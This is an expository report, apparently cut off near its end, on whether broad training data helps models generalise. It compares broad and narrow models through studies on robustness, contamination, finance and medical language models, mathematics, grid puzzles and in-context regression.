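# Does Broad Training Data Make Large Generative Models Generalise Better Than Narrow Ones?

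## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A machine-learning model generalises when it performs well on data it was not trained on. Until a few years ago, most models learned one narrow task, such as labelling the object in a photograph or sorting sentences into positive and negative. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) describes the shift since then towards general-purpose models that each do many such tasks. Developers train these models, usually called foundation models, once on a large, varied collection of data and then reuse them across tasks.

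Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 made this approach famous, and people in other fields now want to copy it. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models on recordings of human brain activity. In *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, Wu, Yu and Yang (2026) note that large language models learned from many kinds of text, and ask whether a model of traffic, rivers and weather would benefit similarly from a wider range of numerical systems.

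In this report, a broad model is trained on many sources, subjects or tasks at once. A narrow model is trained from scratch on one source or for one task. A specialist is any model tuned for a single task, whether it started from scratch or from a broad model.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that breadth improves scores across more situations. A speech recogniser would support it if training on many kinds of recording reduced its mistakes with unfamiliar accents. The strong claim is that breadth gives a model abilities that narrow models lack at any size. This is much harder to establish, because researchers must show that the narrow model keeps failing as it grows. They cannot test every size, but they can enlarge the narrow model several times over and check whether its score on the missing ability improves at all.

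*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) comes close to the strong claim. Its model was a large text-to-video generator, trained further on computer-made clips that each showed one human figure. The model could then handle real footage, several subjects at once, and animals. The paper calls these abilities emergent and attributes them to the rich representations that large-scale video training produces. That may be right, but the generator's original training data presumably included many real animals. If so, the phrase "beyond the training data" applies only to the second round of training.

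Pretraining is the first and most general round of training, as when a company has a model predict the next word across millions of web pages. Curation comes before it and covers choosing, filtering, deduplicating, labelling and mixing the data, such as deleting spam and keeping one copy of a pancake recipe that appears on five hundred sites. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular use, as when a bank trains a model on its own customer letters.

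In zero-shot use, the model gets no examples of the task. For instance, a shopkeeper might just ask it whether a review is angry or pleased. In in-context learning, the model can work out the task from examples in the prompt, such as three reviews pasted in with the right answers. This does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training.

### Four things "generalises better" can mean

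The first meaning is coverage, where the model succeeds because its training data already contained material much like the test. The second is recombination, also called compositional generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines this as systematically recombining previously learned elements to handle new inputs made from them. For example, a model that has drawn red squares and blue circles recombines what it learned when it draws a red circle. The third is learning a task from context, as with the shopkeeper's reviews. The last is extrapolation, which is success on material unlike anything in the training data.

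A single model can generalise much better inside the range of its training data than outside it. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image generators from scratch on simple shapes, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. One set of models learned to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. These models were right 96.8% of the time for unseen radii inside that range, such as 12.5, but only 51.5% of the time for radii outside it. Every training run succeeded at radius 24, and every one failed from 27 upwards. Growing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not measurably help.

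Results were better when the researchers tested recombination by showing every colour and every shape in training but holding back some of the pairings. With the number of images fixed at about 15,000, accuracy on the held-back pairings was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two pairings on average, and 100% when it had appeared in six or more. Adding more images of the pairings already in training did not consistently improve accuracy.

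Wu and colleagues ran a useful check of whether their forecasting model, UNICON, learns from context. The model receives a few examples from an unfamiliar system, each pairing a stretch of past readings with what followed, and then predicts what follows a new stretch. When the researchers removed the examples, scrambled which future belonged to which past, or corrupted the numbers, errors rose on all five systems they tried. So the model was using the relation between past and future in the examples, and extra input alone does not explain its gains.

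Of the four, extrapolation would plainly amount to a difference in kind. So would learning a task from context, provided the task was absent from training, since a model built for one fixed job has no means of taking on another. Better coverage would not, because a narrow model could probably catch up if someone added the missing data to its training set. Recombination is harder to classify, but it counts if the narrow model has seen all the same parts and still cannot combine them, however many more examples of the old combinations it gets. The results on colours and shapes appear to meet that condition, in a toy setting.

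Outsiders often cannot tell which of the four has occurred in a large commercial model. Hupkes and colleagues point out that these models' training data is frequently not public, so outsiders cannot check whether a supposedly new task was new to the model.

### Effective robustness

Much of the evidence concerns distribution shift, where a model is tested on a different kind of data from the data it learned from. Raw scores mislead here because a model that does better on the ordinary test usually does better on the shifted one too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted test, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

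Their remedy was to take 78 standard models, all trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, and fit a line that predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever the line leaves unexplained:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

The researchers fitted the line on a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), because the points fall close to a straight line on that scale.

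Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shift halves a standard model's odds of answering correctly. A narrow model scores 90% on the ordinary test, which is odds of nine to one. The line predicts 4.5 to one on the shifted test, or 81.8%, and the model scores exactly that, so its effective robustness is zero. A broad model scores 80% on the ordinary test, or four to one. The line predicts two to one on the shifted test, or 66.7%, but the model scores 72%, so its effective robustness is 5.3 percentage points. The narrow model is still the better choice for the job because it is more accurate on both tests, which is why Taori and colleagues also track whether a change to a model raises its absolute accuracy on the shifted test.

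The measure works only if there is a line, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives examples of shifts without one. Taori and colleagues also found such a shift in ImageNet-A, a test made only of pictures that one network had got wrong. Weaker models scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones, so the results form a bent curve.

A worse problem arises when the models were trained on different data, because the result can depend on which test is treated as the "ordinary" one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned web pictures, the kind of data used to train the image recogniser CLIP. The web-trained models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models did when the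 ordinary test was drawn from one of the web collections. Each group looked more robust when the ordinary test was foreign to it, because its low score on that test led to a low prediction, which was easier to beat.

Shi and colleagues then predicted accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on both ordinary tests together. The average advantage of models trained on LAION, a large web collection, fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of models trained on YFCC, another collection, fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The main requirement of this correction is knowing what every model was trained on. Still, an effective robustness figure for a broad model means little unless the reader knows which ordinary test it is based on.

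### What else could explain a win

A broad model usually differs from its narrow rival in much besides breadth.

A broad model also has more data than a narrow one, and measuring effective robustness does not always rule out quantity as the reason for any better generalisation. Taori and colleagues did find that cutting ImageNet by factors of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) treats this as a general property of these image tests. But *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that models pretrained on fewer images were less robust after fine-tuning, and that quantity mattered more than any other factor tested. The amount of data could therefore still explain any advantage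 a broad model shows after a large pretraining run.

The next possible explanation is that the model has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). When Sethi and colleagues moved from a model of about 22 million parameters to one of about 306 million, average accuracy rose on unfamiliar counts and positions but not on unfamiliar sizes or rotations. Runs that differed only in their random starting point varied so much that even the gains are uncertain.

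Computing power can make broad training data look more or less useful than it is. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that, in small language models, more diverse training data improved performance only when the training budget was large enough. An experiment with a small budget may therefore make breadth look useless. If the broad model gets a much larger budget than the narrow one, gains from the extra training may be mistaken for gains from breadth.

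The effect of filtering is harder to isolate, because broad datasets are often carefully cleaned too. Taori and colleagues found that several models trained on very large datasets gained one or two points of effective robustness, but one trained on 300 million Google images scored −0.23. They suggested that the variety or the quality of the labels might explain the difference, but could not tell which.

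Contamination, the worst form of coverage, occurs when the training data includes test items, or the test's whole style or domain. *Task Contamination* (2023) found examples of supposedly unseen tasks in the training data of two language models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Both had improved over their parent model on tasks with more than one such example, but scores on tasks seen in training are not truly zero-shot.

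Contamination is harder to catch when the wording differs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data language model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

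They also measured how such duplicates affect scores. Fine-tuning on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the held-back half. Accuracy on the held-back questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up four in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, although the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that the model scored near chance on it even before fine-tuning. Holding back some questions, the usual check, can therefore fail to reveal contamination.

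### A comparison that isolates breadth

The cleanest design keeps the architecture (the layout of the network), the number of parameters and the total data or computing power the same, and varies only the number of data sources. Wu and colleagues did this with one to 20 sources and a fixed computing budget. Models trained on one source did well on that source and poorly elsewhere, and wider training improved results on unfamiliar systems. The fixed budget makes this a demanding test, since each source in the 20-source model got only about a twentieth of it. However, training on a single source may repeat the same examples many times, so the amount of distinct data can still vary between models with the same computing budget.

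Fixing the amount of data closes that gap, and the results are then less uniform. Ramanujan and colleagues fixed the number of pretraining images and compared using more classes of object with using more images per class. Robustness was the same either way, at both 60,000 and 300,000 images. More variety within each class made no difference either. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained small language models on 100,000 words each, drawn from different numbers of children. Word prediction on held-out text improved by roughly 0.09 bits per word with each doubling of the number of children. Scores on the main grammar test did not clearly change, though the paper warns against concluding that diversity never helps grammar.

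Variety mattered a great deal in Sethi and colleagues' work with colours and shapes. Compared with that finding, these results suggest that "breadth" is too coarse a term. Each new pairing of colour and shape was directly relevant to the pairings in the test, whereas extra classes of ImageNet photograph were perhaps of little relevance to the shift to wildlife cameras in new places that Ramanujan and colleagues tested. To make a fair comparison, researchers have to state what they broadened and how it relates to the test.

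The claim also has to specify whether the specialist was pretrained or trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet were much more accurate at the new cameras than models trained from scratch with the same ordinary score. Ramanujan and colleagues got a clear part of that benefit from only 25,000 pretraining images, compared with 129,000 wildlife photographs in the fine-tuning set. Pretraining on inanimate objects alone gave the same robustness as pretraining on animals, and even computer-generated fractals helped somewhat.

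If a specialist fine-tuned from a broad model beats that broad model, the result does not count against breadth, because the specialist also had the broad training. If a broad model beats a specialist trained from scratch, the advantage may come from having had any pretraining at all. Testing whether breadth itself helps requires a third model, pretrained on the same amount of data from a narrower range and then tuned in the same way.

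## Text: general language models against specialised ones

Researchers have often compared general language models with specialised ones in finance, medicine, mathematics and puzzles. Most of these comparisons don't include a model pretrained on the same amount of narrower text, so it is hard to separate the effect of broad data from other differences between the models.

### How predicting the next word can teach many tasks

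A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text and s₁ to sₙ are its tokens. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it.

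Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argued that learning to predict the next word involves learning many other tasks. A narrow translation model learns the probability of an output given an input, whereas a general system must also take the task into account. Ordinary text can express the task, the input and the output together. For example, a model has to translate to predict the last word of "the French for cheese is fromage", and it has to summarise to predict the one-line version that follows "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) at the end of a long post.

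The error on the word "fromage" is the same error that a purpose-built translator would try to reduce. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore do these embedded tasks as well as possible. Real models never get that far, so we can't tell from this argument how much they will learn in practice. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models trained with explicit labels.

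Breadth matters to the argument because demonstrations of any one task are scattered across the web. The most ambitious earlier attempts to train one model on many language tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective. Radford and colleagues reasoned that if each pair counts as one example of a task, a model might need hundreds or thousands of pairs to learn to handle tasks in general. Building that many datasets by hand was impractical, but web pages already contained the demonstrations.

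### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2, the model in that paper, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about eight million web pages. The researchers tested it zero-shot on eight standard language-modelling datasets, and it beat the best published result on seven. On Penn Treebank, a small, widely used dataset, its perplexity was 35.8, against the previous best of 46.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

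The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where GPT-2 scored 42.2 against the specialised model's 21.8. This was the largest of the datasets, so the specialised model had plenty of training data. The benchmark's sentences were also in shuffled order, so GPT-2's ability to follow long passages did not help.

Broad training data alone did not produce the seven wins. Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same pages, and the smallest, with 117 million parameters, had a perplexity of 65.9 on Penn Treebank, far worse than the existing record.

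GPT-2's results were uneven on tasks other than plain prediction. On CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage, it had an F1 score of 55, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. The best supervised system was close to the human score of 89. F1 combines how many of a system's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. GPT-2 summarised news badly, scoring 21.4 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random. Removing the cue "TL;DR" lowered its score by 6.4 points, so the model had connected the cue with summarising.

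Copied test material seems to explain little of this. Radford and colleagues searched the training pages for runs of eight tokens from the test sets and found 3.2% of them on average, compared with 5.9% in the datasets' own training portions. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, leaving out every overlapping example lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. However, this kind of search cannot find reworded test questions, which Spiesberger and colleagues later found to be a common form of contamination.

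GPT-3 followed a year later with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well it could learn a task from the prompt, usually from 10 to 100 worked examples. It answered 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 60.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for question answering. That fine-tuned model scored higher than GPT-3 on Natural Questions, by 36.6% to 29.9%. Another fine-tuned model scored higher on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, by 85.6% to 79.3%.

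Larger models made better use of the examples. Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on 300 billion tokens each. On LAMBADA, putting examples in the prompt cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. In-context learning therefore looks like a good candidate for the kind of ability the strong claim describes, one that narrow models lack at any size. But all eight models learned from the same broad mixture, so the experiment shows the effect of size in broadly trained models and doesn't test what a narrow model of 175 billion parameters could do. Brown and colleagues also left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks from its training. Small controlled experiments can address that question more directly.

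### Finance: BloombergGPT and its rivals

Bloomberg, which had forty years of financial documents, trained its own language model. If broad training data were enough, a company in that position would gain little by doing so. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on text that was 51% financial (filings, news, press releases and finance websites) and 49% general. It was therefore a broad model weighted heavily towards finance. The team had considered training a small model only on finance but wanted to keep general abilities too.

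"BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance" compares its model with three general models of the time, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 across five public financial tasks. BLOOM came second with 54.4, although it had more than three times as many parameters and used over twice the computing power. On Bloomberg's own tests of sentiment, such as whether a news story would raise investors' confidence in a company, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the best general model averaged 35.8.

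Much of this advantage probably came from which documents the training data covered. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues acknowledged that the financial training data probably included the texts from the internal tests, without their labels. On newer documents, the gap in next-word prediction was widest for company filings. Filings usually come as PDFs, which the general models' training collections probably left out.

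BloombergGPT soon lost its lead over general models. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same five public tasks. The table compares GPT-4's scores with those of BloombergGPT, a small specialist model, and whichever of the three older general models did best on each task. The first row gives accuracy and the others give F1.

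| Task | BloombergGPT | Best older general model | GPT-4 | Small specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 36.3 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment towards a named target (FiQA) | 75.1 | 53.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of news sentences (PhraseBank) | 51 | 50 | 86 | 84 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82.2 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

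GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. Bloomberg had drawn its own test samples for some tasks, so gaps of a few points mean little, but GPT-4's 33-point lead on questions about earnings reports is too large to be explained by different samples. Those questions require arithmetic on figures in tables over several turns of conversation. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's size and pretraining made it better at reasoning with numbers.

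That explanation doesn't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of size, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training data. The public test sets may also have been in that data. General training alone was not enough, because ChatGPT, the weaker of OpenAI's two models, scored 74.8 on the headlines, more than seven points below BloombergGPT.

The specialists in the last column had far fewer parameters than GPT-4 but clearly beat it on headlines and names. A fine-tuned model also scored higher, 56.3 to 46.9, on a separate test of finding relations between companies, people and other entities in filings. Most of these specialists started from general-purpose text models such as BERT and RoBERTa, so their wins are not evidence against broad training.

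The best system for finding names, by contrast, was a conditional random field, an older statistical method for labelling words in sequence, with no general pretraining. It scored 82.7 after training on financial agreements much like those in the test. When Li and colleagues trained the same method on a general collection of labelled text, it scored 17.2 on the agreements. GPT-4, with 20 examples in its prompt, scored 56.7. In this case the narrow model beat GPT-4 only when its training data resembled the test data, while GPT-4 was mediocre but usable without any training on the task.

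Newer financial models also do worse than newer general ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, a financial model tuned from the general model Qwen2.5-7B, did better than its parent but reached an F1 of only 15.8%. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with only slightly more parameters, reached 40.0%. The paper concludes that the parent model largely sets the limit on what financial tuning can achieve. Size cannot explain much of Qwen3-8B's lead, which could reflect broader pretraining data, more of it, or better training methods.

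### Medicine: comparing specialists with their parents

The financial comparisons use models from different families and years. Comparing a specialist with the general model it came from is a better way to find out what specialisation adds. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) did this for medicine as part of a comparison of 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks, which ranged from exam questions and dosage-style calculations to open-ended diagnosis.

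General models from the leading companies had the highest win rates. The win rate is a weighted average of how often a model beats the others. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led on tasks with checkable answers, at 0.66, and GPT-5.2 led on open-ended tasks, at 0.64. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 0.60 on tasks with checkable answers and 0.57 on open-ended ones.

Yet most medical models scored higher than the general models they were built from. Medical training raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.32 to 0.38 in the 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.46 to 0.50 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model on the checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but higher on the open-ended ones (0.57 against 0.52). Baichuan-M2 also beat its base model, though that comparison is less fair because only the medical model was trained in step-by-step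 reasoning.

So narrow training after broad training usually helps, at least among models of the same size. All of these models had broad training first, so the results cannot show whether it was necessary. Warner and colleagues expect that further medical training would improve the strongest general models too.

A leaderboard alone can give the opposite impression. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models failed to beat several general ones. The main exception was the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma 3. The paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning does not work, because the models also differed in generation, training scale and overall ability.

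Specialising need not reduce a model's breadth much either. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compared MedGemma with Gemma 3 models of the same size on general-knowledge tests and found only minor losses. The paper's case for the specialist is largely about cost, since the most expensive general model in its comparison cost about 500 times as much to run as the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. A hospital with a limited budget might sensibly choose the specialist even if a frontier model would answer a few more questions correctly.

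### How developers choose and mix the text

"Broad" web text is already a heavily selected sample of the web. GPT-3's recipe shows the usual steps.

Brown and colleagues first filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, keeping pages that resembled collections they considered high in quality. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. GPT-2's developers had relied on human readers instead, taking pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", the discussion site's measure of approval. Unlike earlier researchers, they avoided selecting pages that resembled a particular test because they did not want to assume which tasks the model would face.

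Brown and colleagues then removed near-duplicate documents within and across collections, which reduces repetition and helps keep held-out text out of the training data. They also tried to remove passages that overlapped with the test sets, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They estimated the effect of the remaining overlap, judged it small for most tests, and marked or left out results that looked suspect.

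Finally, the developers mixed the collections, sampling some more heavily relative to their size than others. Filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix, though training used less than half of that collection. Wikipedia had only three billion tokens, but training went through it 3.4 times. Developers who mix text this way accept some repetition in exchange for a larger share of material they trust.

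Filtering out poor text can also remove abilities from a model. GPT-2's developers deliberately dropped pages that were not in English, which left only about 10 megabytes of French, some 500 times less than researchers commonly used for translation without paired examples. When translating French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired examples scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. This only suggests that the lack of French lowered GPT-2's scores, because the rival systems differed from it in many other ways.

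The evidence on the benefits of adding specialist text to general pretraining is firmer. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared two ways of using a small specialist collection. Some models were pretrained only on general web text, then fine-tuned on the specialist text. Others had the same kind of fine-tuning, but the specialist text also made up a small share of their pretraining data. When that share was 5%, the specialist text was used about 33 times during pretraining.

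Models pretrained on a larger share of chemistry text predicted chemistry text better after fine-tuning. They also predicted general text better, because they forgot less of it during fine-tuning. These benefits held for pretraining runs of 40 billion to 200 billion tokens, and mixing in chemistry text during pretraining was more effective than adding tokens or parameters. A model pretrained only on general text is therefore not always the best starting point for a specialised model. However, when chemistry made up a share such as 5%, the better starting model still learned mostly from general text.

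*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) studied how long general training should last when one model first trains on everything and then splits into several copies, each of which continues on one subject. In the general phase, the model learns things every copy needs, such as grammar. With the best division of computing power, this phase could be short. At large budgets, a single model trained on the full mixture needed up to 50 times as much data to match the specialists.

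This seriously challenges the idea that more breadth is always better, because the specialists gained from stopping training on the broad mixture early. However, several specialists together have several times as many parameters as the single model, and somebody has to know which one to use for each question.

### Mathematics: how general were the winners?

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised mathematics systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

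At the 2025 contest, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini, using a mode called Deep Think, scored 35 points, and so did an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the normal time limit.

The two generations were less different than they look. AlphaProof contained a pretrained language model and practised on formal problems that a version of Gemini had translated from many ordinary mathematics problems. Gemini Deep Think had extra training on theorem-proving and was given a collection of good solutions and general hints about olympiad problems. In effect, a broad model with specialist preparation beat specialised systems built partly from broad models, after a year of progress in methods and computing power. The result is good evidence that a separate architecture for each branch of mathematics was unnecessary at this level,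 but much weaker evidence on whether training on novels, recipes and news helped the model prove theorems.

### Tiny networks that solve grid puzzles

The best counterexample to the need for broad training data comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since each puzzle has its own rule, the tests seem designed to be hard for narrowly trained models.

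Yet the Tiny Recursive Model, which was not trained on web text, solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition. The network has only seven million parameters, and GPT-2 had more than 200 times as many. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the network, reported that it did better than most of the large language models it was compared with, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

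The network makes up for its small size by using the same few layers many times. It holds the puzzle, a current answer, and a hidden state that works like scratch paper. It updates the hidden state several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses the hidden state to revise the answer. It can repeat this whole cycle up to 16 times, which lets it correct early mistakes. A network with a single pass would need more parameters to do a computation of the same length, and the extra parameters would make it easier for the network to memorise a small training set.

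However, the small network and the language models were not compared on quite equal terms. The small network's training set included the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, though not the test answers, so its weights could adapt to each rule in advance. A language model usually gets those examples only in its prompt. The small network can also only solve puzzles of this kind, and general models have since scored far higher. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved more than half of ARC-AGI-2. The small network's result still supports the narrower conclusion that poor scores by large language models in 2025 did not mean the puzzles required broad knowledge, since a suitable design and a small amount of relevant data could do better.

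A model's design also matters for ordinary text. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) trained small language models from scratch on separate kinds of data, including web text, code and mathematics. The researchers replaced the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit uses to turn its input into an output, with a curve tuned to one dataset. On all seven datasets, this made training more efficient or improved generalisation.

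The gains often did not transfer to other kinds of data. Curves tuned on web text also worked well on simple children's stories, but those tuned on mathematics did poorly on natural language. A single design for all kinds of text therefore gives up some performance on each. At least in small models, part of a specialised model's advantage can come from its inductive bias, even when it is trained on the same amount of text as a general model.

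### What more children add to a small language model

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* varied breadth while holding the amount of text fixed, which none of the comparisons so far did. It drew 100,000 words of training text from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children's homes. Models trained on text from more homes were better at predicting held-out speech pooled from all the homes.

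The researchers then compared two possible explanations for the better prediction: the number of children, and how closely the word frequencies in the training text matched those in the test text. For each factor, they predicted each training set's score from the others and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for. R² was 0.93 for the match in word frequencies and 0.67 for the number of children.

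This suggests that extra children helped largely through coverage, by making the training text more like the test. The pooled test came from the same group of children, so each added home brought in some of the test's vocabulary. However, the analysis is correlational, and the researchers did not test the models on a child from outside the group, which would have been the obvious way to look for a benefit beyond coverage.

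Similarly, models trained on data from a single child predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95% of this advantage came from words absent from the training data, which made up only 6% of the test. Some were probably names or household terms. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes, with a correlation of 0.91, so little of the pattern seems to require a neural network.

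Variety did not clearly improve grammar at 100,000 words, though it may with more text. With 250,000 words from the children's homes, including more children slightly improved results on the main grammar test under one scoring method, but not clearly under the researchers' preferred method. A second test showed no benefit.

They also trained models on artificial conversations, written either for two-year-olds only or for a mixture of ages two, five and ten. The mixed-age model scored 1.5 percentage points lower on grammar when both models were trained on 200,000 words, and 2.2 points lower at 400,000. When both had 3.2 million words or more, it scored 2.7 to 4.6 points higher. This fits the finding in *Facts in Stats* that variety can help only when there is enough training. But conversations written for ten-year-olds presumably contain more complicated sentences than those written for toddlers,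 so the mixed-age models may have gained from better examples of grammar as well as from variety.

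## Small controlled experiments: how many different tasks a model must see

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks from its training, partly because nobody can list all the tasks in 300 billion tokens of text. Small artificial experiments avoid this problem because the researchers invent the tasks, so they know how many the model was trained on and can test it on a new one.

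### Learning a line from a few points

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks in which a model predicts a number from a list of eight input numbers. Each task has its own eight hidden weights, and the answer is the weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. With one input instead of eight, the weight would be the slope of a line through zero, and the task would be to estimate that slope from a few noisy points.

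The models were small transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most other language models. Each training sequence contained 16 examples from one task, and the model had to predict every y from the examples before it, without being given w. Before training, the researchers drew M sets of weights at random, one per task, and every training sequence used one of these M tasks. They raised M as high as 2²⁰, about a million, while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million. They then tested each model on new tasks, with weights drawn from the same distribution.

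Only the number of tasks changes in this comparison, so it isolates breadth far better than the comparisons in finance and medicine do.

### Two rules the model can end up following

One way to do well in training is to memorise the M tasks. The model checks how well each memorised set of weights fits the examples in the prompt, then takes a weighted average that favours the best fits:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with each pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

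Here ŵ is the model's estimate of the hidden weights, Eᵢ is task i's total squared error on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The p's add up to one. No rule has a lower average error on the training tasks.

The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task of this kind:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, with one example per row, y holds the answers, and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). The σ²I term pulls the estimate towards zero, which keeps the model from fitting noise too closely when it has few examples. With a single input, the formula is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), where the sums run over the examples.

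Suppose a model has memorised two slopes, +1 and −1, and the true slope is 0.5. It sees ten examples with x = 1 and y = 0.5, and the noise variance is 1. The slope +1 misses each example by 0.5, so its total squared error is 2.5 and its weight before scaling is exp(−1.25), or 0.29. The slope −1 misses each by 1.5, so its total is 22.5 and its weight is exp(−11.25), or about 0.00001. The memorising rule gives a slope of almost exactly 1.0, while ridge regression gives 5 / (10 + 1), or about 0.45.

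More examples don't correct the memorising rule. After a hundred, its estimate of 1.0 is even more certain, while ridge regression's estimate reaches 0.495. But the memorising rule is better on the tasks it has memorised. If the true slope were +1, it would be right after ten examples, while ridge regression would estimate only 0.91.

### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising rule and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, their answers moved towards those of ridge regression.

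To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more sequences from the same tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training encouraged memorising. Above the threshold, it brought the models closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps.

The models above the threshold had a higher training error than the memorising rule would have given them. The researchers tested whether this was due to imprecise memorisation, which might also help a model handle new tasks by accident. They compared the transformer with a blurred version of the memorising rule, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.

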